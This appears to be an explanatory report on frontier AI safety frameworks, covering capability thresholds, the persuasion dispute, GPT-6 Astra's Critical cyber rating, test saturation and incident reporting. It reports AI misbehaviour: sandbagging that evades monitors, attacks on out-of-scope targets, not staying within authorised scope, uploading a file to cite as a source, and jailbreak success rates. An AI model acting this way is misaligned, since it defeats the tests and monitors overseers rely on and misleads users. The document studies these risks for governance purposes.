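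| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Anthropic's policy also has capability thresholds, including the CB levels for biology and, for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research corresponds to five times the pace, sustained for several months. If a company were improving its models as fast as METR thinks Anthropic is, it would be at about Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind tests for abilities in the same three areas, and its Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation.

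The current text of OpenAI's safety framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision to bring together safeguards for training and release, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI has published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in fields such as aviation, but accepts that they are not yet that rigorous.

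The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework's bar for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

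| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Determines the level | Determines the level | A source of risk |
| Propensity | No levels, but can lead to stricter safeguards | Part of provisional levels for loss of control | A source of risk |
| Access to tools | Some definitions assume tools | Some definitions assume tools | A source of risk |
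| Influence on people | No category since 2025 | A category without levels | One of four named risks |
| AI research | A category with levels | Part of loss of control | A capability to consider |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's level depends only on its capability. Some definitions assume that the model has tools, but they refer to tools it could use, not those customers have connected. OpenAI considers propensity and access later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. In the calculation of attempts, access and success, the thresholds measure success, while the safeguards are meant to reduce all three. The EU code covers more factors but leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

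A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the 2025 version clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also points out that OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. It set the Critical threshold at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

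OpenAI argued that persuasion does not meet its new criteria. To qualify, a danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, be measurable with tests that closely track the potential for that harm, and cause damage on the scale the framework defines. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2026 the company added that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing before release.

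OpenAI's best argument is the requirement for good tests, because in the British experiments a model's effect on people's opinions hardly predicted its effect on whether they signed petitions. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is less convincing, because it could exclude a gradual loss of trust in elections, however large the damage became. Developers can also monitor a model only while they run it themselves, so monitoring doesn't cover persuasive open models that people run privately.

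OpenAI's framework can cover dangers that are hard to measure, because it includes a list of research categories that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. An evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model, which thezvi quotes, recommended restoring persuasion at least to that list. The list already covers part of persuasion, since its category for long-range autonomy includes tricking people where an attack requires it.

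Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its manipulation experiments suggest that researchers can test models for this risk before release. But the effects varied so much by topic and country that a single threshold would be hard to set.

The EU AI Act counts serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole as a systemic risk, so manipulation that damages an election can qualify even if it kills no one and destroys no property. Better experiments might show whether persuasion can be measured, but not whether a manipulated election belongs in the same class as a biological attack.

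### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI took less than four weeks to decide Astra's cybersecurity level. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and assessments by experts, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day without giving any scores. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

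OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. It expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

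OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented the evidence on 1 September, when the company designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had been made public between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws.

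Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are much closer to real harm than a puzzle score, but they don't fully meet OpenAI's definition, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems without human intervention. In Irregular's tests, the same model did not break into any fully hardened target, though the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". AISI's later results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's decision, although that network had no active defenders.

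The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. In August the company continued smaller-scale work on Astra under the new controls, and it applied the Critical label only when it thought the safeguards were ready for release. This is consistent with the framework's wording if a model does not yet count as Critical when the company "cannot rule out" that it is. But under that reading, a developer could avoid a halt by delaying the label.

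OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend later to approved defenders. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledges that the limits also block some legitimate work on repairing flaws.

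In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests and Sol refused 59%. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about eight attempts. OpenAI therefore adds filters, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and a monitor that can stop a task. Propensity also affected this decision, because Astra made no forbidden attempts in the test based on the Hugging Face breach. For Sol, OpenAI reported a figure of 56% on that test on 1 September and 48% two days later.

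### When tests can no longer clear a model

On many capability tests, a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous and every dangerous model scores high. A low score then shows that a model is not dangerous, but the chance that a high-scoring model is dangerous depends on how many harmless models also score high.

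| Harmless models that score high | Chance that a high-scoring model is dangerous | Harmless models the test clears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 21% | 5% |

In the last row, the test is saturated. A high score barely changes the original 20% estimate, and a developer with a harmless model has little chance of using this test to show that the model is harmless.

If developers restrict a model only once someone proves it dangerous, a saturated test leads to an unrestricted release. In some cases OpenAI has reversed this burden of proof by treating a model as over a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and in February it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's CB-1 classification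 of Claude Mythos 5 is precautionary in the same way.

This makes sense when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 50, safeguards that work are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. But the label then no longer distinguishes a model that has broken into real software from one whose tests have merely become too easy. Astra moved from the second group to the first within weeks because experts tried it on real targets.

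A low score may also stop being reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no sign that Astra did this unprompted, and it broke rules less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. Still, this ability makes both the tests and the monitoring that OpenAI relies on as a safeguard less reliable. For such models, the framework allows OpenAI to use a cautious upper limit on ability instead of the measured score.

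### Do the results support the claims?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers were declaring models safe without explaining why their results showed it. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of its four published biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth, but OpenAI did not explain why these results left o3 below the threshold. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro while publishing only six multiple-choice results in this area, with no human scores for comparison.

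He also thought that the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models. On part of an AI research benchmark, Anthropic scored one version of Claude at 0.21 and the next at 0.24, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older version. The difference between testers was ten times the difference between models, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

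A commenter replied that very high thresholds can be reasonable because the tests leave out the long tasks and memory that real work requires. This is consistent with the laboratory trial in which novices gained no significant benefit from o3 and other models. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3, but readers could not tell from its report.

Some things have improved since. Developers began to base safety claims on their safeguards rather than on their models being too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI published the definition of the threshold alongside its evidence about Astra. METR and MCNAIR have also reviewed some of Anthropic's assessments. In August 2026, test results led OpenAI to pause work within a day, although Stein-Perlman had doubted that such results would affect decisions much in practice.

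His main request, that companies state what result would change their minds, is still largely unmet. OpenAI writes that it sets performance levels in advance to indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but its framework describes the levels only in words. Outsiders can't check whether a model exceeded a level or whether OpenAI changed the level afterwards.

### Measuring the distance to harm

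Carter Musheno of CSIS, a policy research institute in Washington, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to causing a particular harm. As attackers gain resources, they approach what he calls a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. An evaluator would specify the harm, who wants to cause it and what resources they already have. The evaluator would then record which obstacle the model weakens and how much it changes the attacker's speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise. The evaluator would also record which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

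Suppose a harmful project needs ten things. A novice has two, and a model supplies four more, so the novice still lacks four. A well-equipped laboratory has eight, and the model supplies the other two, so the laboratory can now finish the project. A trial with novices would not detect this greater danger, even though the model gives novices twice as much help.

OpenAI's biology thresholds already partly follow this approach by distinguishing novices from experts, but its cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do without specifying who uses it. Musheno wants government agencies, national laboratories and independent experts to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. These comparisons would be more useful than a single score, but slow and partly secret, and nobody could run a realistic trial with a hostile state. The proposal also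 lacks a way to weigh the rungs, although one missing material can matter more than five missing skills.

Musheno recommends protecting whatever obstacle AI is weakening, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This would reduce the danger from models whose developers have no safety framework.

### Incidents and outside evaluators

OpenAI now lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. It used the breach of Hugging Face both for the propensity test and to check whether its safeguards would have stopped the attack. Incidents can lead to action where capability thresholds cannot. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra was already at the highest cyber level, so no capability threshold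 could have distinguished between the two models.

This evidence depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes rules OpenAI introduced on 16 September. Under these rules, researchers report cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company also disclosed six earlier incidents that day. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. Outsiders learned of this eleven months later, after several more models had come out.

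Outside evaluators supply evidence too, but they do not make the decision. OpenAI promised in August to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. More than three weeks after the release, the press reported AISI's finding that Astra had attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations. Within OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute about the staff behind this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

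### Proposals for shared limits

In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. At the start of December, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

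OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate during training, so a developer could use it as a warning before a model is finished.

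Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A better harness does not change a model's perplexity, but it can greatly improve the model's results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. A limit based mainly on perplexity would be easier to evade than one that also covered tools and access, because a company could stay within it while giving the same model far more power to act.
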